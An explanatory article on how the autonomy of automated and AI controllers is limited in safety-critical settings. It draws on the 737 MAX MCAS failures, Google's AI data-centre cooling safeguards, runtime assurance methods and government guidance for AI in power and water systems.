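# Safeguards and limits on autonomy for AI systems in safety-critical settings

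## What it means to limit a machine's autonomy

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now operate equipment as well as answer questions. Some adjust the cooling of large buildings, some drive taxis, and some, which engineers call AI agents, use software tools to carry out long jobs on live computers. A mistake can cut off a service or injure someone. Someone therefore has to decide how much such a system may do on its own, and it is not obvious whether that should be the company that builds it, the company that runs it or a government. This problem predates AI, because aircraft, railways and power stations have relied on automatic controls for decades. Much of the vocabulary for limiting a machine comes from those fields.

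A safety-critical setting is one where a system's failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. An example is a hospital ward where a pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Critical infrastructure means the services a society depends on, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and large computing services. Operational technology (OT) is a narrower category that covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The controller that starts a pump when a water tank runs low is OT, but the office computer that prints the water bill is not. These categories only partly overlap. A telephone network is critical infrastructure even though most of its faults hurt nobody, while a fairground ride can kill people but isn't critical infrastructure.

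### Capability, autonomy and authority

Calling an AI system "powerful" conflates several properties that a designer can set separately. Capability is how well the system can do a task. Autonomy is how much it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Authority is what it has the technical access and permission to change, however capable it is.

A machine can be extremely capable and have almost no authority to act. Suppose a program forecasts a city's electricity demand better than any engineer, but can only display the forecast on a control-room screen. A bad forecast does harm only if someone acts on it. A motorised garage door has simple electronics and almost no capability, but it fully controls a heavy slab of metal, so it needs a safety sensor and the program does not.

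A system may also be able to do things it has no permission to do. For example, a program that still holds a password its owner forgot to revoke can make unauthorized changes. This difference matters much more for a capable AI agent than for a garage door, because the agent may find a way to act that its designers never considered. Its written permissions are then a poor guide to what it can do.

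### The kinds of limit

A built-in limit is part of the system itself. In an AI system, it comes from training, written instructions or the system's own software. A chatbot's refusal to give out a home address is one example. Built-in limits are cheap, go wherever the system goes, and can stop the mistakes and misuses that designers foresaw. But they share the system's faults. If the software accepts a false measurement as true, a limit inside that software relies on the same measurement.

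External limits sit outside the system and include permissions, separate monitors and interlocks. Permissions usually follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its present task needs. Engineers use the term runtime assurance when a trusted monitor corrects or replaces a complex controller near a safety limit. An interlock can, for example, cut the power when someone opens a cabinet. A device or procedure counts as a protective layer if it prevents harm even after the normal controls fail, as a boiler's relief valve does.

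As a rough test, a limit is external rather than built-in if it would still hold with every line of the system's own software wrong. An external limit can therefore stop failures that nobody predicted, but it cannot stop harm within the range it allows or harm that comes by a route nobody thought to guard.

Human approval, often called "human in the loop", means that a person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. It can stop an action that a competent person would recognise as wrong in the time available. It does not help with actions that must happen within milliseconds or that the approver does not understand, and a person who has already accepted hundreds of requests may not read the next one. The same name is sometimes used for a weaker arrangement, in which the machine acts without approval and a person can step in to stop it. This is a veto, and it works only if the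 person notices that something is wrong.

A fallback is the simpler behaviour or state that a system moves to when it cannot continue safely. For example, a lift with a fault stops and holds its position. Fallbacks keep a fault from growing if something detects the fault and the simpler state is safe. Stopping is safe for a lift, but an aircraft in mid-air cannot stop.

Legal duties apply to people and companies. A law can require a manufacturer to build in any of these limits, test them and report failures, and a regulator can order a whole fleet out of service. But a law cannot stop a machine in the seconds when it goes wrong, and a regulator can act only on problems it knows about.

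### MCAS, which was not AI

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, had nearly all of these limits in some form, and most of them failed together. The system at issue, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was a flight control law, which is a set of fixed rules in the aircraft's flight control computers, and it did not use AI. Its capability was tiny, but it had authority over the aircraft's tail and the autonomy to use that authority without any action by the pilots.

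The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as a tight high-speed turn or the approach to a stall. (A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep.) MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended down and the column felt heavier. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gave another reason for MCAS in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019): Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like older 737s that their pilots would need no simulator training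 to fly it.

In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests showed that it needed more movement at low speed, where control surfaces have less effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the original. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation still went only to 0.6 degrees. Boeing also did not include the new limit in its safety assessment of the stabiliser. It did brief the FAA's flight-test staff and revise another document, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may never have known about the change.

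The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but on any one flight a single computer ran MCAS, and it read only the sensor on its own side. Boeing accepted this largely because it had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, for which a probability of one in 100,000 was low enough. For the next class up, "hazardous", the limit is one in ten million, which generally means taking measurements from two sensors. A "hazardous" rating would also have required Boeing to trace how a single fault could spread through the system. Boeing based its classification on the belief that pilots would notice the movement, respond within three seconds and use the trim controls to bring the aircraft back into balance.

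MCAS had a built-in limit of 2.5 degrees, but it applied to each command separately. A pilot could bring the nose back up with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. The only limit on the total movement was the end of the stabiliser's travel, which two uncorrected cycles were enough to reach.

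Every 737 also has an external limit, a switch that cuts off nose-down movement of the stabiliser when the pilot pulls back on the control column. MCAS had to move the nose down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and an engineer had fitted it just before the aircraft's previous flight. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain repeatedly countered it with trim, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The pull on the control column rose to 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

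On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two 737 Max accidents to 346. MCAS had activated repeatedly in both accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, and neither aircraft had a cockpit indicator to warn of a failed sensor.

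FlightGlobal reported that Boeing at first defended the design on the ground that pilots could disable MCAS by following an established procedure. In principle, they could do so with switches beside the thrust levers that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight eventually used them, after 12 MCAS activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds. Both Lion Air crews had pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed, but working out the cause took minutes. The pilots had never heard of the function they could override, because their manuals did not mention it. A stall warning was also shaking the column, and several misleading messages had come up at once.

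*Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) also lists Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida component supplier as sharing the blame with Boeing. But good maintenance and a better-briefed crew would have been ways to survive the design's flaw, and KNKT's central complaint was that one failed sensor could set off the whole sequence.

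The first legal response also relied on pilots. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. The FAA intended this as an interim step, with more to follow as the investigation continued. The Ethiopian crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019.

### The redesign

Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft needs it, or something comparable, to meet the rules on control feel. Boeing changed when MCAS may act, how often, and how far in total. The computer now reads both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and the related speed-trim function switch off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can activate only once per high-angle event, and it resets only when the aircraft returns to a low angle.

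The computer also disables MCAS if the stabiliser moves a set amount away from its position when MCAS first acted. Boeing chose that limit so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone, without using the trim or cut-out switches. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to take effect, given the other changes.

A single activation may still move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Apparently a movement of that size is tolerable if it happens once and the pilot can overcome it. As an exception to the two-sensor rule, MCAS continues with one sensor if the electronics detect a failure in the other's circuit. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would produce only one activation.

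During the review, Boeing and the FAA also found a very rare computer fault that a crew could survive only by reacting in time. In response, the FAA adopted the principle that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This reversed the original assumption about pilots. Each flight control computer now checks the other's stabiliser commands and can shut them off when they disagree with its own calculation for a total of one second. This check is an external limit on the computer being checked, but an imperfect one, because both computers run the same software and an error common to both could go undetected.

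If MCAS fails, the fallback is to fly without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* concludes that neither MCAS nor speed trim is necessary to fly the plane, and also remarks on how little Boeing had to change to make MCAS harmless. The FAA's position is that the MAX needs MCAS to be legal, because the rules require a certain control feel in flight conditions that airliners seldom enter. Boeing and the FAA tested the aircraft's basic stall behaviour with MCAS on and off, and it complied both ways.

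The new limits are compulsory. The FAA's final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), replaced the 2018 order and required US owners to make the changes before their aircraft could fly again. US airline pilots also had to complete special training. The fleet was grounded for 20 months, and the work took the FAA more than 60,000 hours. Flying magazine reported both the FAA administrator's "100 percent confidence" and continuing criticism from victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who objected to the review process and alleged close ties between the agency and Boeing.

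### Where people disagree

Disagreements over AI in safety-critical settings are mostly about where to set limits and who has to prove what before anyone loosens them.

One view is that a new system should start with little authority, or under human approval, and gain more as evidence from tests and experience accumulates. The FAA took this approach with the Boeing 737 MAX after March 2019, barring passenger flights until Boeing and the airlines had met a list of conditions. The argument for starting with tight limits is that fatal mistakes can't be undone and there is little evidence about a system before it has seen real use. The usual objection is that a system that would have been safer than people saves no one while it sits idle. Another problem is that a system's behavior under close restriction may not show how it would behave with more autonomy.

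Others would judge a system by its safety record against people's. If a machine injures fewer people than the humans who would otherwise do the job, then insisting on perfection leads to avoidable deaths. This argument is strong where accidents are common enough to count, as on the roads, but it works badly for rare disasters. When a system has run for *n* hours without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. KNKT estimated that the whole MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Even with no failures, those hours would have ruled out only rates worse than about one in 170,000 hours. Showing a rate of one in ten million hours from the record alone would take 30 million failure-free hours, sixty times what the fleet had flown. The record also comes from a particular version of the system,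 so earlier hours are much weaker evidence after a change like the one from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Another proposal is to leave the system unchanged and limit its surroundings with interlocks, separate networks and narrow permissions. This is probably most attractive for modern AI, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an inspector can read. If a pump physically cannot exceed a safe pressure, it matters much less what the software controlling it has learned. But someone has to foresee the routes to harm, and a limit in the surroundings can obstruct the system's job. On the Lion Air flight, for example, the 737's column switch would have cut off the nose-down command as soon as the captain pulled back, but Boeing had disabled it because MCAS could not work otherwise.

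## A learned controller for data-centre cooling

Data centres turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers, pumps and cooling towers carry away. Too little cooling makes the computers slow down or shut off, and too much wastes electricity. By 2018 Google had given a learned system direct control of this equipment in several data centres, without a person approving each action. Mistakes here are easier to recover from than mistakes in flying a 737, because a large cooling system takes minutes to respond, which usually leaves time to correct a bad command, and because Google already had rule-based controls that could take over.

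### From advice to control

Hand-written rules handle cooling imperfectly, because the machines interact in complicated ways and engineers cannot write a rule for every mix of weather and workload. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of a learned alternative, which only gave advice. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would not push the plant past its operating limits.

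In a live test, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. The published evidence was thin, mainly a graph of one typical day on which engineers switched the recommendations on and then off. Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

The main limit on this system was human approval. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explained why Google removed it. The operators had learned useful things from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether the savings were possible without the manual work. The people giving approval therefore prompted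 its removal, because of the workload. In August 2018, MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reported that the algorithm was managing cooling at several data centres by itself.

### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, software in Google's cloud collected readings from the cooling system's sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and future energy use. The software discarded combinations that broke its safety constraints and sent the data centre the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system there checked the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. The next cycle started from new readings, so the software could adjust if the cooling system had not responded as predicted.

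Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. One is uncertainty estimation, in which the software calculates its confidence in each of the billions of actions it could choose and eliminates those with low confidence. This guards against a well-known weakness of learned systems, which can produce a precise prediction even for a situation unlike anything in their training data.

The next safeguard is the operators' own bounds, which the system checks twice. One list of constraints is in the cloud software, as a built-in limit, and the other is in the local control system, as an external one. Constant communication between the cloud and the local system is also a safeguard, presumably because a data centre that lost contact with the cloud could otherwise keep following an old instruction.

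The other safeguards handle problems that arise after an instruction has taken effect. Monitoring is continuous, and if the AI system violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The transfer is gradual because a sudden change in pumps and fans could cause further problems. The ordinary on-site rules remain available as a backup. Operators do not have to approve each instruction, but they can exit AI control at any time, and their commands take priority over the system's.

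Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later, as the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. These figures measure energy per unit of cooling, so the gap between 30 per cent and the earlier 40 per cent does not show how much the safeguards reduced savings. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The company chose all these limits itself, and the people who would have to deal with an overheating data centre set the bounds.

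### The same method in two other buildings

Google's account leaves out most details of how the system works, but *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) supplies many of them. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building-management systems, adapted a similar algorithm to cool a university campus and a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn a good score, and here a better score meant that the plant used less energy.

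The algorithm sent targets, such as a water temperature or a pump flow, to the plant's existing controllers, which then worked to reach them. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and set 12 values. There were 59 limits on its actions. For instance, a chiller's target temperature had to lie between 40 and 52°F, and the software could guarantee this by never proposing a value outside the range. Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as the temperature of the water the plant would deliver over the next 15 minutes. These measurements depend partly on weather and demand, so the software could only predict whether an action would keep them within limits.

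It made the predictions with ten neural networks that had the same structure but different random starting points. Where the ten disagreed, the software treated the prediction as uncertain. An action passed only if

average prediction + spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average. With a spread of 0.3 the total is 44.9, and the action passes. With a spread of 0.6 the total is 45.2, and the software rejects the action even though its best guess is that nothing will go wrong. From up to 100,000 candidates, it usually chose the survivor with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 per cent of the time it tried a promising but uncertain survivor instead, to collect more informative data.

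Writing the constraints down was hard. A facility manager could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of the resulting constraints contradicted each other and left the software with no permitted action. Others were stricter than the plant needed, which the team discovered when the old rule-based controller did things that the new one was not allowed to do. This comparison was much more likely to reveal constraints that were too strict than ones that everybody had forgotten.

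The handover procedure deliberately made AI control easier to stop than to start. AI control began only after an operator flipped a switch. It ended automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount or if the software produced no action, and either DeepMind's team or Trane could end it manually. After a manual shutdown, only Trane could switch it back on.

For three months at each site, the team alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. This is a much better test than comparing with past performance. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it kept measurements within their limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under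 heavy load, when the equipment was close to full capacity, which left less to optimise.

The trials ran between seasons and were too short to show how much each safeguard contributed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is.

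### Cooling controllers in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on savings from AI cooling is still hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) describes growing use and reported double-digit savings, but warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve. Google's 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, which reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre from a controller that learned from past records.

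*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, describes a more cautious design. It uses a digital twin, a simulation that sensor readings keep in step with the real plant. Several learned controllers propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. If an action would break a limit, the software moves it to the nearest safe action. The software then selects the best candidate, and an expert may approve it, change it or fall back on a conservative strategy. On a real cooling system, this saved up to 4.09 per cent compared with conventional control, without breaking the operator's service commitments.

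The optional expert check restores some of the human approval that Google had removed. One reason may be that operators trust AI less than they did. Zhang and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of respondents confident in AI-based decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, largely because operators had become more aware that AI can fail in new ways and is hard to inspect. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) states that supercomputer operators would also be reluctant to rely on an opaque optimiser.

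Commercial products are moving towards faster control. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's accounts, now runs Phaidra, a company that makes AI agents for data centres. Its *Liquid Cooling Agent* controls cooling for liquid-cooled computers, whose chips can heat quickly during a sudden burst of work. Phaidra, as the seller, claims that the product reacts in seconds rather than minutes, and that in tests with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital it reduced temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C. Phaidra also promotes it as a way to save energy by running the cooling water warmer. Doing so would offset some of the improvement by reducing the margin for error. Automatic limits matter more when that margin is smaller and the controller acts too quickly for anyone to approve its actions.

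Designers can try to make such limits work by penalising dangerous temperatures during training, in the hope that the controller learns to avoid them, or by correcting its actions afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting a cooling controller's actions, combined with training it on examples of acceptable behaviour, led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did.

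### How runtime assurance works

The central idea of runtime assurance is to correct a system during operation. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes as pairing an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller that can take over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Engineers then have to show only that the simple controller is safe and that the switch happens in time, not that the advanced controller always chooses well.

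Timing the switch to a backup is the difficult part. Suppose a room is warming by 0.5°C every five minutes towards a limit of 27°C, and the backup chiller takes ten minutes to start. The room will warm by another degree in that time, so the monitor must switch by 26°C. If it waited until 27°C, the room would pass the limit before the chiller started. Google's cooling system had the same general structure, but its automatic failover came after a safety constraint was violated. That can work if operators set the constraint well below the temperature that causes damage.

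Shielding is a gentler approach that leaves the advanced controller in charge and uses a filter to block or replace only the individual actions that would be unsafe. The Nanyang and Alibaba system corrects actions this way, substituting the permitted action closest to the one proposed. Such a filter needs a precise rule for what to permit, and a control barrier function is one way to provide it.

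A control barrier function, usually written *h*, measures how far a system is from its limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the usual condition for a system that changes continuously:

rate of change of *h* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all at the limit. In a simple version for a controller that acts in steps, each step may use up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining margin.

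Suppose a room is at 24°C, its limit is 27°C, and the filter lets each step use at most 20 per cent of the remaining margin. The margin is 3°C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.6°C, to 24.6°C. To save energy, the learned controller proposes cutting the fans from 80 to 50 per cent of full speed, which would warm the room to 25.5°C. That is below the limit but would use half the margin in one step, so the filter replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted action. If each percentage point of fan speed changes the temperature by 0.05°C, the fans can be cut by 12 points, to 68 per cent.

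At the next step the margin is 2.4°C and the room may warm by 0.48°C, to 25.08°C. The allowance keeps shrinking, so the temperature approaches 27°C without reaching it. The controller can still get the room to 25.5°C, but in four steps instead of one, which leaves more time to react if something else goes wrong.

### When the model, the sensor or the fallback is wrong

That guarantee depends on the prediction and the thermometer being accurate. The table shows the true temperature in °C when the learned controller uses its whole allowance at every step. In the last row, the room starts at 26°C but the thermometer reads 24°C.

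| Situation | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model and sensor | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 25.5 | 25.8 |
| Fans matter twice as much as predicted | 24.0 | 25.2 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| Unpredicted extra heat of 0.5°C per step | 24.0 | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Thermometer reads 2°C too low | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 27.8 |

The filter works surprisingly well even when the estimate of the fans' effect is wrong. The room warms twice as much as predicted, but the next reading shows the smaller margin and the filter becomes stricter. Extra heat from a source the model leaves out is more dangerous because it does not shrink as the room nears the limit. It pushes the temperature past 27°C on the fourth step, even though the filter approved every action.

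A designer can protect against such errors by assuming the worst case. If the filter allows for 0.5°C of unpredicted warming at each step, the controller can plan at most 0.1°C of warming when the room is at 24°C, and none once it reaches 24.5°C. This protects the room from errors of that size but keeps it about 2.5°C below the limit, so the operator pays for extra cooling. Google probably made a similar trade-off when it chose a narrow operating range.

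It is also hard to tell whether a learned model is sound. At first, Luo and colleagues had mainly records from the old rule-based controller, which had repeatedly chosen the same actions. Their networks learned to predict the plant's behaviour quite accurately without using the actions at all, so they scored well on past data but were useless for judging a new action. The team caught the problem by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling experts expected. They eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, which had operated the plant in more varied ways, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one. A sound model may also become inaccurate within months, because chillers lose capacity as dirt and scale build up and recover it after cleaning.

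A bad sensor is worse than a bad model in that the next reading does not correct it. In the last row of the table, the room passes its limit on the second step while the display shows 25.1°C. Something similar could have happened at one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, where a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer on the shared water pipe. The main thermometer determined whether the plant met its 45°F limit, so the algorithm learned to set the chiller to 47°F to make the main thermometer show 45°F. This saved energy and was correct as long as the main thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm and every check that used it would have passed. A second check does not help if it uses the same false reading, which is why the redesigned MCAS compares two sensors.

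The fallback needs testing too. In the building trials, the old rules that were supposed to take over also broke the stated constraints at times, sometimes because the constraints were too tight. The rules had a long record of use, but nobody had proved them safe. A learned controller may also leave the plant closer to its limits than the rules would have, and a fallback that works from its usual starting point may not work from there. If the only working chiller breaks down on a hot day, the filter has no permitted action to choose and the old controller cannot provide more cooling. That leaves only a protective layer, such as the computers' own automatic shutdown.

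### Controllers built on general-purpose models

The cooling example suits runtime assurance well because each action is described by twelve numbers and the limits are inequalities. Engineers are now building machines around foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of data such as text or images. Some of these models turn a camera image and a spoken instruction directly into a robot's movements. Phaidra already combines reinforcement learning with large language models in its data-centre agents, although its public description does not make clear which of them directly controls equipment.

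A filter can still check a robot's speed, but it needs a reliable account of the robot's surroundings. Or, who runs the technology company STATE16, gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives the instruction "move to the target pallet". At 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

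to stop. If something blocks the robot's view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not proceed at that speed. But an out-of-date map may show an empty aisle. The instruction is harmless, the model is confident, and the speed controller accepts the command because the map says there is room. Or calls this a silent failure, because the machine keeps running normally on a false picture of the world. A control barrier function cannot detect it, and it also cannot tell whether the instruction makes sense or the site's rules permit the action.

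One possible remedy is to check continuously whether the machine's situation has changed. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate software layer that checks a robot's proposed actions, monitors their execution and starts a recovery when something goes wrong. In 1,000 simulated trials, it stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, about as many as other methods that check actions before execution. Changes in conditions during an action were harder to handle. The simulated robot continued unsafely 22.2 per cent of the time with the layer, compared with every time without it. That is a large improvement, but a relief valve that failed that often would not pass an inspection, and a real warehouse is harder to monitor than a simulation.

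In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make a stricter proposal, which keeps the foundation model away from the controls. The model would interpret scenes, suggest plans and help write specifications, while simpler components that engineers can check would control the machine. The model would have to pass on an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties, and output "unknown" when the evidence is poor. A Simplex-style layer would guard the machine during operation. Zheng and colleagues reason that nobody can yet verify a large foundation model directly, because of its size and because nobody can fully specify what it should do in an open-ended environment.

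This seems the most sensible of the proposals for machines that can hurt people, though it is a research agenda rather than a tested product. It also has the weakness seen in the warehouse example. If the model leaves a person out of its description of the scene, the verified components will plan a valid route through where the person is standing. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry over into these descriptions, so they want later checks to treat the descriptions as uncertain. The restriction also has a drawback, since much of the appeal of a general-purpose model is that it can handle situations nobody has described in advance.

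Adding more AI controllers creates a further problem, because decisions that are reasonable separately can be harmful together. Belter and Głąbowski study telephone networks, where one program may increase capacity while another saves energy on the same equipment. A data centre could have this problem if one system controlled the fans and another decided which computers got the next batch of work. If each may use 20 per cent of the temperature margin, a room at 24°C could reach 25.2°C in one step instead of 24.6°C. The filter has to check the combined effect of their actions, so somebody must have the authority to divide the margin between them.

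## AI in electricity and water systems

Google itself set the limits on the cooling controller in its own buildings. Power grids and waterworks serve people who have no say in how the operator runs them and usually can't switch suppliers, so governments take a closer interest in what AI may do there. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners set out their advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The partners were the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

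The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It deals mainly with machine learning, AI agents and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Utilities have used statistical formulas and fixed control rules for decades, and the agencies regard these as simpler to manage.

### Where AI is used in a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial plant with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. The agencies used it to map where AI is already used or could be. The table's middle column gives examples from an imaginary waterworks.

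| Level | In a waterworks | AI uses on the agencies' map |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pressure sensors, valves, pump motors | Readings that help train models |
| 1: local controllers | The controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and alarms for one treatment line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
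| 3: site-wide supervision | Records and maintenance plans for the whole works | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, purchasing, company-wide analysis | LLMs and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data, detection of cyberattacks |

Most of these uses produce a forecast, a warning or a suggestion. Only the level 1 models, which are small and do narrow jobs, come close to operating equipment. LLMs are typically used at the top levels, far from the equipment.

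An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm. The agencies describe a fictional company that uses AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The system can read plant data but cannot change anything, and the only risk the agencies name is that the company might replace parts too early. Missing a fault seems worse, because the generator will fail without warning if the maintenance crew has stopped making its own inspections.

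The map is also useful only to a utility that knows which of its systems contain AI. Manufacturers now build AI into some OT devices, and some of these need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise buyers to demand a list of the software components, details of where the models run, and control over when the AI features are on.

### How AI can fail there

A learned model loses accuracy when conditions stop resembling its training data, which engineers call drift. Suppose a waterworks uses a model to set the dose of a treatment chemical from the cloudiness of the river, then starts drawing from a second river with different chemistry. The model will keep producing doses that look normal, even if they are wrong for the new water.

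LLMs also hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. The agencies therefore conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant. LLMs have improved since December 2025, but better average performance would not be enough to overturn this judgement. If a safety device may fail in at most one emergency in a hundred, the 3/*n* rule implies that an LLM would have to handle about 300 realistic emergencies without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets this standard. The result would hold only for that version of the model and for emergencies like those in the test. A relief valve is easier to test, because an engineer can put it on a bench and raise the pressure until it opens.

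The judgement is about who or what makes the decision, so it does not rule out using an LLM to summarise readings for a person. The agencies also list the danger that the person may then make a decision based on a false summary.

It is often hard to work out why a model produced an output, which slows repairs and complicates audits. Researchers are developing tools to explain models' decisions, but the agencies consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

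False alarms are a more ordinary problem. In a hypothetical example, a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which has a developing fault. The model detects 95 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 2 per cent of healthy pumps, so on an average day it raises about 20 false alarms and one real one. An operator who checks every alarm will spend most of that effort on healthy pumps, and after a month may stop checking them all. If each alarm stopped its pump automatically, the works would lose about 20 healthy pumps a day. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real faults occur, because a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful its alarms are.

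Operators who rely heavily on AI can also lose the skills they need to run a plant by hand, and they may miss whatever the AI misses. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI against other sources, such as a separate sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator who knows how a healthy pump sounds may notice a fault without relying on the model.

### The limits that the agencies recommend

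The agencies want humans involved in critical decisions, but they don't ask for a person to approve everything. If an AI system only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are warier of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem may grow before anyone notices it. They advise utilities to limit such control when no human is in the loop, but they don't call for a ban.

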